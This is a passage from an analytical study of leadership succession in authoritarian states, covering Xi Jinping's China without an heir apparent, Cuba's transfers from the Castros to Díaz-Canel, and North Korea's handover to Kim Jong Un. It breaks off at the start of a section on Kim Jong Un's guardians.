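*Authoritarian Resilience* (Nathan, 2003), the classic statement of the optimistic view, attributed the party's survival after the Tiananmen protests of 1989 largely to the rules that increasingly governed succession. Jiang had served his full time in office and was the first leader of the People's Republic who did not choose his own successor. The army and the retired elders had stayed out of the decision, and the old Politburo had chosen the new one by consensus. In the same issue of the *Journal of Democracy*, Bruce Gilley (2003) thought that China's political institutions remained far weaker than a rapidly modernizing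 country needed.

Nathan predicted in his article that Hu would become chairman of the military commission in March 2003 and that Jiang would lose any direct role in politics, but this forecast failed within weeks. He had reasoned partly that the age limit would require Jiang to retire, although he acknowledged that the rule did not explicitly cover the military chair.

Fewsmith thinks the institutions never existed, and his best example is the age limit. Nathan describes it as a rule that the Politburo adopted by consensus in 1997, with a one-time exemption for Jiang, who was 71 and promised to retire in 2002. Fewsmith points out that the new limit of 70 removed Qiao Shi, one of Jiang's rivals, and that Jiang lowered it in 2002 largely to remove another, Li Ruihuan. Both accounts can be true, since the Politburo may have agreed to the limit for the sake of order while Jiang wanted it to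 remove rivals.

Fewsmith argues that the 2002 transfer rested on Deng's 1992 decision, which Jiang was too weak to overturn, and that Hu inherited "the position, but not the power". But Deng had died in 1997 and could no longer enforce his decision. Jiang was held to the plan by colleagues who found it useful. Fewsmith allows for this when he writes of a balance of power at the top. Nathan made much the same point in 2003, attributing the strength of the rules partly to the "absence of anyone with supreme power to upset these rules".

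Nathan and Fewsmith agree on most of the facts and on the mechanism, but they define institutionalization differently. By 2019 Nathan counted a political system as institutionalized if leaders pursue power through established channels, and he noted that Xi had purged rivals through the existing discipline commission and changed the constitution by lawful amendment. Fewsmith's definition requires rules that limit the struggle for power, including the leader's part in it. A study of succession needs Fewsmith's stricter standard, because subordinates cannot use a rule to predict when a ruler will leave if he can lawfully rewrite it whenever he likes.

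### What the 2022 congress settled

Nathan's view implies that the norms should survive a strong leader, with only a few, contained breaks. In 2019 he thought Xi would probably take a third term, and that this would be "a single break in the norm, rather than a total breakdown", so everyone else should still retire on the usual pattern. MacroPolo (2021), a research site on China, was even more confident. It found that none of 79 recent personnel changes had broken the age norms and called the age ceiling "as durable as ever".

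If Fewsmith is right, a strong leader would probably keep the rules that help him and ignore the others. Groups outside his circle would probably lose their places at the top, making the next succession harder.

At the October 2022 party congress, Xi took his third term, as both scholars had expected. Two other leaders were also exempted from the age limit. Zhang Youxia, a general who became senior vice chairman of the military commission, kept his Politburo seat at 72, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, joined the Politburo at 68. Li concludes that the norm survived, since other leaders over the limit left, including Li Zhanshu, a close associate of Xi. She regards the exceptions as isolated and deliberate. Nathan's prediction about the age limit held up well, though he had not foreseen that the exemptions would extend beyond Xi.

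Li Keqiang, the premier, and Wang Yang both left the Standing Committee before they reached 68, which had not happened at any previous congress in Li's data. The party officially described them as stepping aside voluntarily for younger leaders. Two ordinary Politburo members under the age limit also lost their seats, including Hu Chunhua, who was 59.

Fewsmith wrote in 2019 that only three prominent figures linked to the Communist Youth League, Hu Jintao's base of support, had survived the 2017 congress. They were Li Keqiang, Wang Yang and Hu Chunhua, and all three left the Politburo in 2022. Nathan had listed seven Xi allies young enough to continue in 2022. All seven stayed, and most sat on the new Standing Committee. Age still decided who had to leave, but among those young enough to stay, closeness to Xi was a much better guide than age to who did.

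The congress could not test Fewsmith's remaining prediction, that excluded groups will challenge the leadership when Xi weakens or dies. Nathan accepts that the risk is real, and he listed the lack of a regular succession process among the dangers of centralized power. But in 2019 neither scholar thought the system was close to collapse.

### Who can hold a ruler to a rule

The retirement rules constrained each leader roughly as far as other people could enforce them. In 2002 Jiang's colleagues could hold him to his promise to retire as general secretary, but they could not, or did not, make him give up control of the army, whose senior officers he had promoted. In 2012 few people in the coercive forces would have helped Hu stay in office. By 2018 Xi had replaced much of the military command and had used the discipline commission against the people most able to resist him.

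Li's evidence that the age limit survives fits this explanation. Xi can enforce the limit on everybody below him and has good reason to, since each retirement opens a seat that he can fill. Its survival among Politburo members therefore doesn't show that it could ever remove a general secretary. Li also finds that the party's leaders have left at no consistent age or length of tenure. Between 1949 and Xi's arrival in 2012, the party had six leaders. One died in office, three were purged and only two retired, so the case for a settled norm at the very top always rested on two retirements.

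Still, a rule that nobody can enforce may be useful as a warning. Xi could not stay past the two-term limit without openly violating the constitution, so he had to ask parliament to change it, which revealed his intentions five years before his second term as president was due to end. Rivals who controlled part of the army or the police could have used such a warning to organize. Xi's opponents had two weeks' notice of the March 2018 vote, in which two deputies voted against the change.

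## China without an heir apparent

China deleted its term limit in 2018, so its next transfer of power has no set date. Officials also do not know who will take over, because China has had no heir apparent, a person publicly placed to be the next leader, since Xi Jinping replaced Hu Jintao in 2012. Both men joined the Politburo Standing Committee at least five years before taking over, then became state vice president and a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, so the generals knew each man before he commanded them.

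Under Xi, the party has stopped grooming a successor through the vice presidency and the military commission. Czin (2025) points out in *Plotting the Course to Xi's Fourth Term* that none of the last three vice presidents sat on the Standing Committee while in office, and that no civilian has joined the military commission since Xi took charge of it.

### The leaders chosen in 2022

The Twentieth Party Congress in October 2022 produced a seven-member Standing Committee. The table gives the age each member turns in the year of that congress and in the year of the next.

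| Member | Main post | 2022 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | General secretary, president, military chairman | 69 | 74 |
| Li Qiang | Premier | 63 | 68 |
| Zhao Leji | Head of parliament | 65 | 70 |
| Wang Huning | Head of the main advisory body | 67 | 72 |
| Cai Qi | Head of the party's Secretariat and General Office | 67 | 72 |
| Ding Xuexiang | Executive vice premier | 60 | 65 |
| Li Xi | Head of the discipline commission | 66 | 71 |

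(Czin lists Li Qiang as born in 1956. The usual date is 1959, and he is over the age limit in 2027 on either.)

Only Ding could stay on in 2027 under the convention that leaders retire at 68. But he was already 60, and Hu and Xi had each become general secretary at 59. He had spent much of his career as an aide, most recently running Xi's office, and had never governed a province or held a military post.

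The rest of the 24-member Politburo offered little more. Czin counts ten members, including Ding, born in the 1960s and so young enough to continue in 2027. The youngest, born in 1964, would be about 63 if they took over in 2027 and 68 after a single term. If Xi stays until 2032, all ten will be at or near the conventional age limit before the post opens. That limit has not stopped a general secretary from staying on, so their ages don't disqualify them, but a party preparing a successor on the old model would have promoted someone about ten years younger.

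### Sun Zhengcai and Hu Chunhua

In 2012 the Chinese Communist Party promoted Sun Zhengcai and Hu Chunhua to the Politburo. Both were 49, and many observers saw them as the next generation's leaders. They rose at the same congress where Xi Jinping took over, so he inherited them more than he chose them. This followed Deng Xiaoping's practice of having each generation of leaders pick its successors' successors, and it gave Xi little reason to protect either man.

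Sun ran Chongqing, a municipality in the southwest. In July 2017, three months before the next party congress, the party abruptly dismissed him and gave the job to Chen Min'er, whom Pei (2017) described in *China's Upcoming Party Congress* as a protégé of Xi. A court later sentenced Sun to life in prison for bribery. Hu Chunhua became a vice premier in 2018 but never reached the Standing Committee. In 2022 he lost his Politburo seat at 59, the age at which Hu Jintao and Xi had become general secretary. The party announced no charge against him, and he kept a seat on the Central Committee.

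Outsiders have a poor record of identifying successors to Chinese leaders. In 2017 *Foreign Policy* published an article claiming that Xi had already chosen Chen Min'er as his successor, but Chen has still not reached the Standing Committee.

### The October 2026 plenum and the fall of Chen Jining

The Central Committee met in Beijing from October 26 to 29, 2026, and set the Twenty-first Party Congress for the second half of 2027. Most analysts expect it in the autumn. Loo (2026) reports in *China's Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* that 162 full members attended, compared with 203 at the committee's first session in 2022, and that total attendance was the lowest for a plenum in decades. The meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 people from the party, including Ma Xingrui, a former Politburo member. If Xi died before the congress, this depleted committee would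 have to elect his successor.

Purges have shrunk the military commission further, from seven members in 2022 to two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin, whom the plenum also elected to the Politburo. Xi did not use the empty seats to bring in a younger civilian, which would have been the clearest sign of an heir.

Four weeks later, on November 24, the state news agency Xinhua announced that Chen Jining, 62, the party secretary of Shanghai and a Politburo member, was under investigation. Its two-sentence report, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation* (2026), gives no detail beyond "suspected severe violations of discipline and laws". According to The Straits Times' *China investigates Politburo member Chen Jining, state media reports* (2026), he is the fourth member of the 2022 Politburo to fall, after Ma and two generals, He Weidong and Zhang Youxia.

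Chen was an environmental scientist with a doctorate from Imperial College London. He had been president of Tsinghua University, environment minister and mayor of Beijing before becoming party secretary of Shanghai, a post that Jiang Zemin, Xi and Li Qiang all held before joining the top leadership. In October 2025 the Yale political scientist Daniel Mattingly called him a potential successor who might take over in 2032.

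The reason for Chen's fall is unknown. Yang (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Succession Conundrum*, argues that being so well placed to succeed Xi may have been Chen's greatest liability. This fits the crown-prince problem, but the three Politburo members who fell before him were born in 1950, 1957 and 1959, too old to be long-term heirs, so the campaign clearly removes people for other reasons as well. Chen may have been corrupt, or connected to someone who was. Bishop (2026), in *Another Politburo member goes down*, says he has no idea what got Chen into trouble, and that the rumor in the preceding weeks had concerned Yuan Jiajun, the party secretary of Chongqing.

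Whatever the cause, nine of the ten younger members from 2022 remain, and they have now seen what can happen to a colleague whom foreigners call a future leader.

### What the rules say if the leader dies suddenly

Xi holds four posts, counting the party and state military commissions separately, and the rules for refilling them differ.

| Post | What the published rules provide | What they leave open |
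|---|---|---|
| State president | The vice president succeeds | Little |
| General secretary | A plenum of the Central Committee elects one from the Standing Committee | Who calls the meeting, and who leads the party until then |
| Chairman, party military commission | The Central Committee decides | Who commands until it does |
| Chairman, state military commission | Parliament elects one | Who holds the post until parliament meets, normally in March |

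Only the presidency passes automatically. Article 84 of the state constitution (English text from the CYRILLA legal database) gives it to the vice president, currently Han Zheng, a 72-year-old former Shanghai party secretary. If both offices were vacant, the head of parliament's Standing Committee would act as president until parliament elected a new one. The president can declare war or a state of emergency, but only to carry out decisions by parliament or its Standing Committee. In *Xi Jinping's Succession Dilemma*, published by Asia Society in early 2024, the analyst Neil Thomas suggests that a president who took office this way could still work with the head of parliament to obstruct a rival's government or issue emergency decrees.

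The obstacle for the party leadership is that only a general secretary can convene the Politburo. Thomas thinks Cai Qi would be best placed to get around this. Cai heads the Secretariat and could argue that, as the Politburo's working body, it is entitled to call a Politburo meeting. He also heads the General Office, which has authority to interpret the regulations on how the Central Committee works and would probably be the first to learn that Xi was ill.

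Thomas then works out how few supporters a contender might need:

1. A Politburo meeting needs a majority of its members, or 13 of 24. Those 13 could convene a plenum.
2. A plenum needs a majority of the Central Committee's 205 full members, or 103.
3. A majority of the 103 present, or 52, could elect the general secretary.

The 52 votes would have to include the 13 from the Politburo. The total depends most on the last step, which assumes that election requires only a majority of the members present. If it required a majority of all full members, the figure would be 103. Thomas's totals also predate most of the purges, and the published number of seats no longer matches the number of people able to fill them. He does not expect anyone to win with 52 votes, since a new leader would want the appearance of unanimity and would need the support of the security services and the propaganda system.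 The calculation is more useful as a warning that a faction could claim to have followed the rules while most of the committee was absent.

A plenum could add a new member to the Standing Committee and elect that person general secretary at the same session.

The largest gap concerns the army. Neither the party constitution nor the state constitution names anyone to act for the chairman of the Central Military Commission in his absence. In 2022 the commission had two vice chairmen and four other members, who together could have kept orders flowing. Now the only one left is Zhang Shengmin, a vice chairman whose job has been to investigate officers for corruption. He could issue orders, but the rules don't require regional commanders to treat them as the chairman's.

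Under National People's Congress (2021) rules, only the Presidium, the group that runs each session of parliament, can nominate a new state military chairman, so the post cannot be filled between sessions. However, parliament could hold a special session, and a party plenum would presumably elect a general secretary and fill the party's military chair on the same day, as it did in 2012. The gap might then last only days.

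In the days when the post of military chairman was vacant, an automated system that took orders only from the chairman would have no commander. If its designers had tied it to the state president instead, control would pass immediately to Vice President Han Zheng, whom the party never chose as its leader.

### Why Xi has not named anyone

Most explanations for the lack of an heir begin with authority. Thomas argues that officials would start cultivating an heir and taking political cues from him, even if he only followed Xi's orders, and that in a crisis he would give discontented insiders someone to rally around. Hans Jørgen Gåsemyr, a Norwegian researcher interviewed by Norway's public broadcaster in *Hvem skal styre Kina etter Xi Jinping?* (Solheim and Lote, 2026), thinks the leadership may be trying not to look like a regime on its way out.

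Distrust is a related motive for not naming an heir, and it has many precedents in Chinese history. Mao turned on his first heir, Liu Shaoqi, and his second, Lin Biao, died in a plane crash while fleeing the country. Deng removed Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang. Jiang Zemin supported Xi's rise and then lost most of his influence under him. Xi has also made many enemies through his anti-corruption campaign, so he has to consider whether a successor would protect him and his family in retirement.

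A lack of suitable candidates is a less convincing cause. Xi chose the 2022 line-up and could have filled it with people in their early fifties. The shortage mostly results from his earlier decisions, though it will restrict him from now on. Czin expects the officials who rise in 2027 to be the protégés of Xi's protégés, people he barely knows. Xi has tried out no civilian on the military commission in 14 years, so his wish to preserve his authority seems to me the best explanation, with distrust close behind. Outsiders can hardly tell these two motives apart, because both would lead him to do the same thing.

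Xi also has reasons to plan. The journalist Chun Han Wong argues that Xi's vision for China may not survive him without a smooth succession, and Thomas accepts that a secret plan could exist. Yang mentions the precedent of the Yongzheng emperor, who in the early eighteenth century chose his heir in secret and left the name for officials to reveal at his death. Secrecy keeps the heir from becoming a rival but also from building any support, so such a plan would work only if the people who opened the document were willing to obey it.

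### Forecasts and rumors

Nearly everyone expects Xi to take a fourth term as general secretary in 2027, which would keep him in office until 2032, when he will be 79. Most of these forecasts rest on the same fact, that he has no heir apparent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Xulio Ríos, a Spanish China specialist quoted in Infobae's *Xi prepara su cuarto mandato sin delfín y con la cúpula diezmada* (2026), says that the absence of a successor strengthens the expectation but does not make it certain.

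Analysts differ more about what comes afterward. Thomas thinks the most likely precedent is the transfer from Mao to Hua Guofeng, whom Mao chose only about five months before he died. If Xi named no successor, Thomas would expect a contest between networks of Xi's followers, chiefly officials who knew him in Fujian province and those who knew him in Zhejiang. In 2024 he judged the Fujian group better placed to use force, partly because it probably included He Weidong and Miao Hua, who were on the military commission. Both have since lost their seats, so that advantage has shrunk, although Cai Qi, another member of the group, still oversees the unit that guards the leaders.

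Czin, who studies Chinese politics at the Brookings Institution, thinks the main question for 2027 is whether Xi will name an heir, and that naming one would only begin the contest. He expects younger officials to compete for Xi's favor while retired allies try to influence the outcome. *After Xi*, a 2021 joint study by CSIS and the Lowy Institute, considered scenarios from a peaceful transfer to a split at the top if rivals forced Xi out, and warned that he might have pushed China toward a destabilizing succession crisis.

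Stories that Xi has lost control or is about to leave are rumors, but they circulated widely enough that Jamestown Foundation's *Terminal Authority* set out three scenarios for his position. None of the predicted departures has happened, and in October 2026 Xi presented the main resolution to the plenum himself. Rumors about Chinese leaders are sometimes true, though. According to ChinaTalk's *Xi's Military Meltdown*, many China specialists were astonished when the talk about Zhang Youxia proved true.

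Czin proposed a better test in August 2025. He argued that losing officials Xi had recently promoted showed strength, while losing the men closest to Xi would be a sign of real danger. He counted Zhang Youxia, whose father had served alongside Xi's, among them. Zhang fell within a year, and Xi kept control of both the party and the army. Either the test was too sensitive, or the damage takes longer to appear. In an analysis written before the October plenum, Czin and a colleague, Allie Matthias, leaned toward the second possibility, warning that Xi can replace the men he purges but not the trust he had in them.

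The 2027 congress will offer a more direct indicator of whether Xi is preparing a successor. If a civilian in his fifties joins the Standing Committee and becomes a vice chairman of the military commission, Xi will have restored the path that he and Hu followed. Promoting Ding Xuexiang or Yuan Jiajun would be weaker evidence, because both will turn 70 in 2032.

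## Cuba's transfers from Fidel Castro to Raúl Castro to Miguel Díaz-Canel

Cuba has transferred power twice since 2006, first from Fidel Castro to Raúl Castro and then to Miguel Díaz-Canel. Each time, the outgoing leader was still alive and gave up his posts in stages, and no faction openly challenged the result. Unlike Xi Jinping, who has left open both his departure date and his successor, Raúl Castro let Cubans know both in February 2013, five years before he handed the presidency to Díaz-Canel.

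### Fidel's provisional delegation

On July 31, 2006, an aide to Fidel Castro read a proclamation on state television announcing that Fidel, who was 79 and had ruled since 1959, had undergone intestinal surgery. The government kept the details secret. Fidel delegated his main posts "provisionally" to his brother Raúl and divided his favorite programs in health, education and energy among other officials. The energy program went to Carlos Lage, a vice president who had managed much of the economy since the 1990s.

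Raúl was already in line to take over most of Fidel's powers when Fidel fell ill. The constitution then in force made the first vice president the stand-in for a sick president, and Raúl was first vice president. He was also second secretary of the party and had been minister of the armed forces since 1959. In China today, different people hold whichever of those deputy positions exist.

| Post | Fidel to Raúl | Raúl to Díaz-Canel |
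|---|---|---|
| President | Provisionally July 2006, in full February 2008 | April 2018 |
| Supreme command of the armed forces | Provisionally July 2006, in full February 2008 | April 2018, with the presidency |
| First secretary of the party | Provisionally July 2006, in full April 2011 | April 2021 |

Raúl was acting president, according to the German broadcaster DW, until parliament elected him in February 2008, a few days after Fidel announced that he would not accept another term. Raúl took longer to succeed him as party leader. The party had not held a congress since 1997, and Reuters' *Cuba's Communist Party postpones key congress* (2009) reported that Raúl had postponed the next one, saying that it might be the last under the "historic leadership" and must be done right. It met in April 2011. A few weeks earlier, Fidel had written that he considered himself to have resigned as first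 secretary in 2006, which surprised many Cubans. It had therefore been unclear for almost five years who formally led the party. This did little harm because the two possible leaders were brothers who agreed in public.

### Why nobody contested it

Cuban officers in 2006 knew who would control their next promotions because Raúl had been in charge of them for 47 years. His network also ran the secret police. In the summer of 1989, when a court condemned General Arnaldo Ochoa and three other officers to death for drug trafficking, Fidel dismissed the interior minister and gave the ministry to General Abelardo Colomé Ibarra, one of Raúl's closest subordinates, who ran it until 2015.

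By Tullock's reasoning, Raúl was a dangerous heir because he was a brother only five years younger than Fidel and had commanded the army for decades. Yet he waited to succeed Fidel instead of trying to overthrow him. He may have been loyal, or he may have judged that soldiers would not follow him against Fidel, who had far more prestige. It is unclear from this case alone which explanation is right, and the case is poor evidence that brothers are generally safe heirs.

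Fidel's survival helped Raúl as well. In 2008 parliament granted Raúl's request to consult his brother on the most important decisions. Fidel kept publishing newspaper columns and lived until November 2016, and during those years an opponent of Raúl would have had to explain why Fidel supported him. But Fidel could also have recovered and taken his posts back, which would have been easy until 2008 because he had handed them over only provisionally.

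### The removal of Lage and Pérez Roque

Many observers expected Lage to become first vice president in 2008, but Raúl chose José Ramón Machado Ventura, a 77-year-old veteran of the guerrilla war. In March 2009 the government removed Lage, 57, and the foreign minister, Felipe Pérez Roque, 43, in a wide reshuffle. Both men published letters admitting mistakes. Foreign press reports later described secret recordings in which they had joked about the aging leaders, so they may have lost their jobs for disloyal talk rather than for being potential successors.

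Whatever the motive, the removal mattered to the succession because both men had risen as protégés of Fidel, did not owe their careers to Raúl, and were the best-known civilians of the younger generation. If Fidel had died with the two still in office, anyone unhappy with Raúl could have gathered around them and claimed to be defending Fidel's wishes. Because Fidel was still alive, he could rule that out himself by writing that "the honey of power" had awakened ambitions in them.

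### An heir without an army

Raúl's successor, Díaz-Canel, had a very different background. An engineer born in 1960, he had run the party in two provinces and served as minister of higher education. He became first vice president in February 2013, on the day Raúl began what he said would be his last term. In April 2018 parliament elected Díaz-Canel president with 603 of 604 votes, while Raúl remained the party's first secretary for three more years.

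In his farewell speech as president, Raúl set out the rest of the timetable. Díaz-Canel would serve two terms as president, become first secretary of the party in 2021, and keep the party post for a few years after leaving the presidency to help his successor settle in. Raúl also said that Díaz-Canel was the only one left of a dozen young officials the leadership had groomed.

The two transfers dealt with the crown-prince problem in opposite ways. Raúl could have overthrown Fidel but chose not to. Díaz-Canel had no troops and no wartime record, so Raúl could, at little risk, name him as heir five years before handing over power. But such an heir may still need his predecessor's support after he takes office.

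### The limits on age and terms

At the 2011 congress Raúl proposed that senior leaders serve no more than two consecutive five-year terms. The constitution Cubans approved by referendum in 2019 applies this limit to the president, who can't return to the post afterward. It also originally required a president to be at least 35, and no older than 60 when first elected. Parliament elected Díaz-Canel under the new rules in October 2019, when he was 59, and again in 2023, so he must leave the presidency in 2028.

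The constitutional limit does not cover the first secretary, although the same constitution places the party above the state. The party has its own guideline of two terms. At the 2016 party congress, Raúl also proposed maximum ages of 60 for joining the Central Committee and 70 for taking a senior party post, but the congress re-elected him at 84 and Machado Ventura at 85.

In July 2025 parliament removed the upper age limit for presidents, a change officials justified by citing the aging population. The old rule would have barred the prime minister, Manuel Marrero, who will be 64 when the presidency next becomes vacant. It is unclear whether the leadership had him or anyone else in mind.

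Raúl gave up both posts after two terms in each, when nobody could have forced him to, which supports the view that Cuba has institutionalized its successions. Xi has not done the same. But Raúl had proposed the term limits himself, so his departure did not show that they could bind an unwilling ruler. Parliament removed the age ceiling after only six years, before it had excluded anyone from the presidency.

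The party's ninth congress was due in April 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *Cuba's communist party postpones congress, citing economic crisis* reports that the Central Committee unanimously postponed it, without setting a new date, after Raúl suggested this in a letter. He was 94 and had retired from the party leadership in 2021. The delay extended Díaz-Canel's current term as party leader.

In *Cuba no necesita más dilaciones, necesita soluciones*, a June 2026 speech, Díaz-Canel (2026) said that postponing the party congress did not prevent any necessary changes, because bodies such as the Central Committee could act on matters that congresses had decided. He was defending economic reform, but by the same logic a Central Committee plenum could replace a first secretary without waiting for a congress. Cuba's successions are better described as personalized transfers carried out through institutions.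 The term limits have held so far because Raúl Castro, who proposed them, kept to them.

### Who controls the army, its companies and the police

The president is legally the supreme commander of the armed forces, so Díaz-Canel has held that authority since 2018. General Álvaro López Miera, who rose under Raúl and became armed forces minister in 2021, runs them day to day. Díaz-Canel has no military career of his own.

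The army also has its own money through GAESA, a business conglomerate with interests in hotels, ports, shops and banking. GAESA's size is disputed. *Southern Command Targets GAESA* (Diaz, 2026) cites estimates of 40 to 70 percent of the formal economy, but the article appeared in an outlet hostile to the Cuban government and summarizes a publication linked to the US military. *Cubadebate Defends GAESA* (Ramirez, 2026) reports that Cuban state media dismissed the attention to the company as an "opportunistic digital campaign".

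GAESA's lack of outside supervision is easier to establish. In 2024 Cuba's comptroller general, Gladys Bejerano, told an interviewer that her office did not audit GAESA, and parliament replaced her within months. General Luis Alberto Rodríguez López-Calleja, Raúl's former son-in-law, headed the conglomerate until his death in 2022. A first secretary who cannot inspect the army's accounts has a weaker hold on its generals than the party's formal power over appointments suggests. *Economic Power of Cuba's Military and GAESA* (Flores, 2026) describes a study by the platform CubaxCuba, which concluded that, because of the military's economic power, putting the army under civilian authority would not be enough for a transition to democracy. A civilian who leads the Communist Party faces some of the same difficulty.

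US sanctions are now shrinking the conglomerate. In June 2026 several sources told AFP that GAESA had begun to shed companies so that their foreign partners would not become targets of sanctions (*Conglomerado militar cubano reestructura empresas en medio de sanciones de Washington*, 2026). Generals with less income of their own may depend more on the party, or may have less reason to defend it.

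The interior ministry, which runs the police and State Security, has obeyed Díaz-Canel in one serious test. On July 11, 2021, less than three months after he became first secretary, thousands of people protested in towns across the island. He went on television to call the government's supporters into the streets, and the ministry's forces suppressed the protests. Raúl attended a Politburo meeting that day. This is good evidence that the police will act against protesters when the old leader and the new one agree, but not of whom they would follow if the two disagreed.

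### Raúl Castro without an office

The economic crisis of 2026 has made Raúl's influence easier to see. The United States has restricted Cuba's oil supply since January. The Tico Times' *Cuba Weighs Major Economic Reforms After Raúl Castro Gives Approval* describes blackouts of more than 30 hours and shortages of food, fuel, drinking water and medicine. The Cuban government blames the US measures. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the Cuban army's conglomerate, according to Common Dreams' *Cuba Denounces ‘Cruel and Ruthless Aggression’ of US* (2026).

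On June 17 the Central Committee held an extraordinary plenum on reforms that would give private business and foreign investors more room. Raúl, who had turned 95 two weeks earlier, joined by video. The leadership presented a signed letter in which he wrote that transforming the economy was "what best serves the Revolution today", and the party announced that he was "fully in agreement", according to EFE's *Raúl Castro "está plenamente de acuerdo" con las reformas* (2026). The committee approved the package. Díaz-Canel holds both top posts, but he evidently thought that reforms this large needed Raúl's endorsement.

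Raúl also has a role in foreign policy. Díaz-Canel told reporters that he and Raúl had guided the talks with Washington together, and denied that the leadership was divided. Raúl's grandson, Raúl Guillermo Rodríguez Castro, took part in those talks, according to WLRN's *Cuba’s Communist Party approves emergency economic plan opening to private enterprise* (2026). Rodríguez Castro is the son of the late head of GAESA and long served as his grandfather's bodyguard.

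This kind of standing works only through people who choose to respect it. If Cuba's security forces ran on an automated system that obeyed whoever was president, Díaz-Canel would have gained full command of them in 2018, and a letter from Raúl would have had no effect. If the builders had instead tied the system to Raúl personally, he would still command it in retirement, and it would have no commander when he died. Cuba has no such system, so both outcomes are projections. In either case, the country would lose its present arrangement, in which one man holds the offices and another can settle disputes.

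### The US case and the end of the founding generation

On May 20, 2026, the US government announced an indictment of Raúl and five others over the 1996 shooting down of two civilian planes flown by Brothers to the Rescue, a Cuban exile group in Miami. Raúl was minister of the armed forces in 1996. On October 19, Florida's attorney general added a charge of conspiracy to commit first-degree murder and issued an arrest warrant, though he acknowledged that Raúl was unlikely to come to Miami (Fischer, 2026, *Florida brings more charges against former Cuba president Raul Castro*). Díaz-Canel called the US charges a "political maneuver" meant to help justify military aggression (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. issues arrest warrant for Cuba's Raul Castro*).

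The charges make the kind of retirement Raúl chose riskier. A leader who steps down depends on his successor for protection, and any future Cuban government could now offer to hand Raúl over in a deal with Washington. So far Díaz-Canel has stood by him. A photograph published with Jamaica Gleaner's *Communist party approves emergency economic plan* (2026) shows Díaz-Canel and Raúl's grandson together at a rally outside the US embassy two days after the indictment. Díaz-Canel also has a practical reason for loyalty, since abandoning Raúl could turn the generals against him.

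Raúl's generation is disappearing. Ramiro Valdés, Cuba's first interior minister, died on June 21, four days after the plenum, aged 94 and still a deputy prime minister, according to Xinhua's *Fallece el comandante de la Revolución Cubana Ramiro Valdés Menéndez* (2026). He had built up State Security in the 1960s and ran the ministry again from 1979 to 1985. The Castros removed him from the ministry both times but later brought him back into the leadership. Diario de Cuba's *Murió Ramiro Valdés Menéndez, arquitecto de los aparatos de seguridad del castrismo* (2026), an obituary in an opposition outlet, reports that he supervised energy, telecommunications and computing in his last years.

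Díaz-Canel still held both top posts at the end of November, according to Cubadebate's *Encabeza presidente Díaz-Canel acto de solidaridad con Palestina* (2026). If he follows the constitution, he will hand over the presidency in 2028, when Raúl would be 96. If Raúl dies before then, Díaz-Canel himself would have to vouch for the next president to generals who do not owe him their careers.

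## North Korea's arranged succession and the execution of Jang Song-thaek

Raúl Castro has been able to support his heir for years after leaving office. Kim Jong Il, who ruled North Korea from 1994, could not count on living long enough to do the same. After a stroke in August 2008, he had to prepare his son Kim Jong Un, then in his twenties, to take over, and he had to leave behind people who would protect him. Two of the most important were Ri Yong-ho, the army's chief of staff, and Jang Song-thaek, Kim Jong Il's brother-in-law. Within two years of his father's death, Kim Jong Un had dismissed Ri and had Jang executed.

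### Twenty years of preparation, then three

Kim Jong Il had inherited power very differently. He joined the Politburo in 1974, and his father, Kim Il Sung, presented him to the public at a party congress in 1980. He became supreme commander of the army in 1991, three years before his father died. All this time he supervised the party department that vets senior appointments, so many of the officials who had to accept him in 1994 already owed him their posts. Even so, Ken Gause, an analyst at the American research organization CNA, judges that Kim finished consolidating power only in 1998, when a new constitution took effect (Gause (2014), in *North Korean Leadership Dynamics and Decision-making under Kim Jong-un*).

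Kim Jong Il was in his mid-sixties and had no declared heir when he had his stroke. His eldest son, Kim Jong-nam, had fallen out of favor. Kenji Fujimoto, a Japanese chef who had cooked for the family, wrote in a 2003 memoir that Kim Jong Il thought his second son too soft and preferred the youngest, Kim Jong Un. Leadership circles learned in January 2009 that Kim Jong Un would be the heir. He was then about 25, though the state has never published his birth year. By Tullock's reasoning, a son that young was a safe heir for an old ruler, but his youth also left him without followers.

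Kim Jong Il therefore began appointing other people to senior posts. In February 2009 he made Ri Yong-ho chief of the General Staff, which commands the army's operations, and put Kim Won-hong, a military security officer, in charge of organization in the army's political bureau. Jang joined the National Defense Commission, then the country's top military body, that spring and became a vice chairman in June 2010. Kim Jong Il had purged him twice before, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. By then Jang had shown he could rebuild his position, and only Kim Jong Il had been able to discipline him.

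### The party conference of September 2010

On September 27, 2010, Kim Jong Il made his son a four-star general. A party conference, the first since 1966, met the next day and filled vacancies in party bodies that the elder Kim had long neglected.

| Person | Rank | Party posts after the conference | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim Jong Un | General | Vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, Central Committee member | His father |
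| Kim Kyong-hui (Kim Jong Il's sister, Jang's wife) | General | Full Politburo member | Family standing |
| Jang Song-thaek | None | Alternate Politburo member, member of the military commission | Police, trade, the party department supervising both police and courts |
| Ri Yong-ho | Vice marshal | Member of the Politburo's Presidium (its standing committee), vice chairman of the military commission | The General Staff |

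Kim Jong Un, the heir, formally ranked well below Ri because he had no Politburo seat. But both were vice chairmen of the military commission, where Ri, a general, could introduce Kim to the commanders. Jang received a lower rank than his wife. Kim Jong Il may have wanted his blood relatives to outrank a man who had married into the family, though nobody outside the family knows.

The heir had held these posts for only fifteen months when Kim Jong Il died on December 17, 2011. The state announced the death two days later.

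### The men beside the hearse

At the funeral on December 28, Kim Jong Un and seven officials walked beside the hearse. Outsiders took them to be the new leadership.

| Official | Position at the time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Jang Song-thaek | Vice chairman, National Defense Commission | Executed December 2013 |
| Ri Yong-ho | Chief of the General Staff | Dismissed July 2012 |
| Kim Yong-chun | Minister of the armed forces | Lost the ministry April 2012 |
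| Kim Jong-gak | Acting head of the army's political bureau | Became minister April 2012, lost the post that November |
| U Tong-chuk | Day-to-day head of the secret police | Last seen in public February 2012 |
| Kim Ki-nam | Party secretary for propaganda | Stayed in the leadership until 2017 |
| Choe Tae-bok | Party secretary and chairman of parliament | Stayed in the leadership until 2017 |

All five men with a position in the coercive forces lost it within two years, while the two elderly civilians kept theirs. Not every loss was a punishment. Kim Jong-gak went on to run the military university, and in 2018 he briefly headed the army's political bureau again. U may have had a stroke, as the South Korean press reported. According to another account, he had been compiling secret files on officials who might obstruct the heir, and when Kim Kyong-hui discovered the files, she and Jang arranged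 for Kim Won-hong to take over the secret police.

### How the guardians were meant to work

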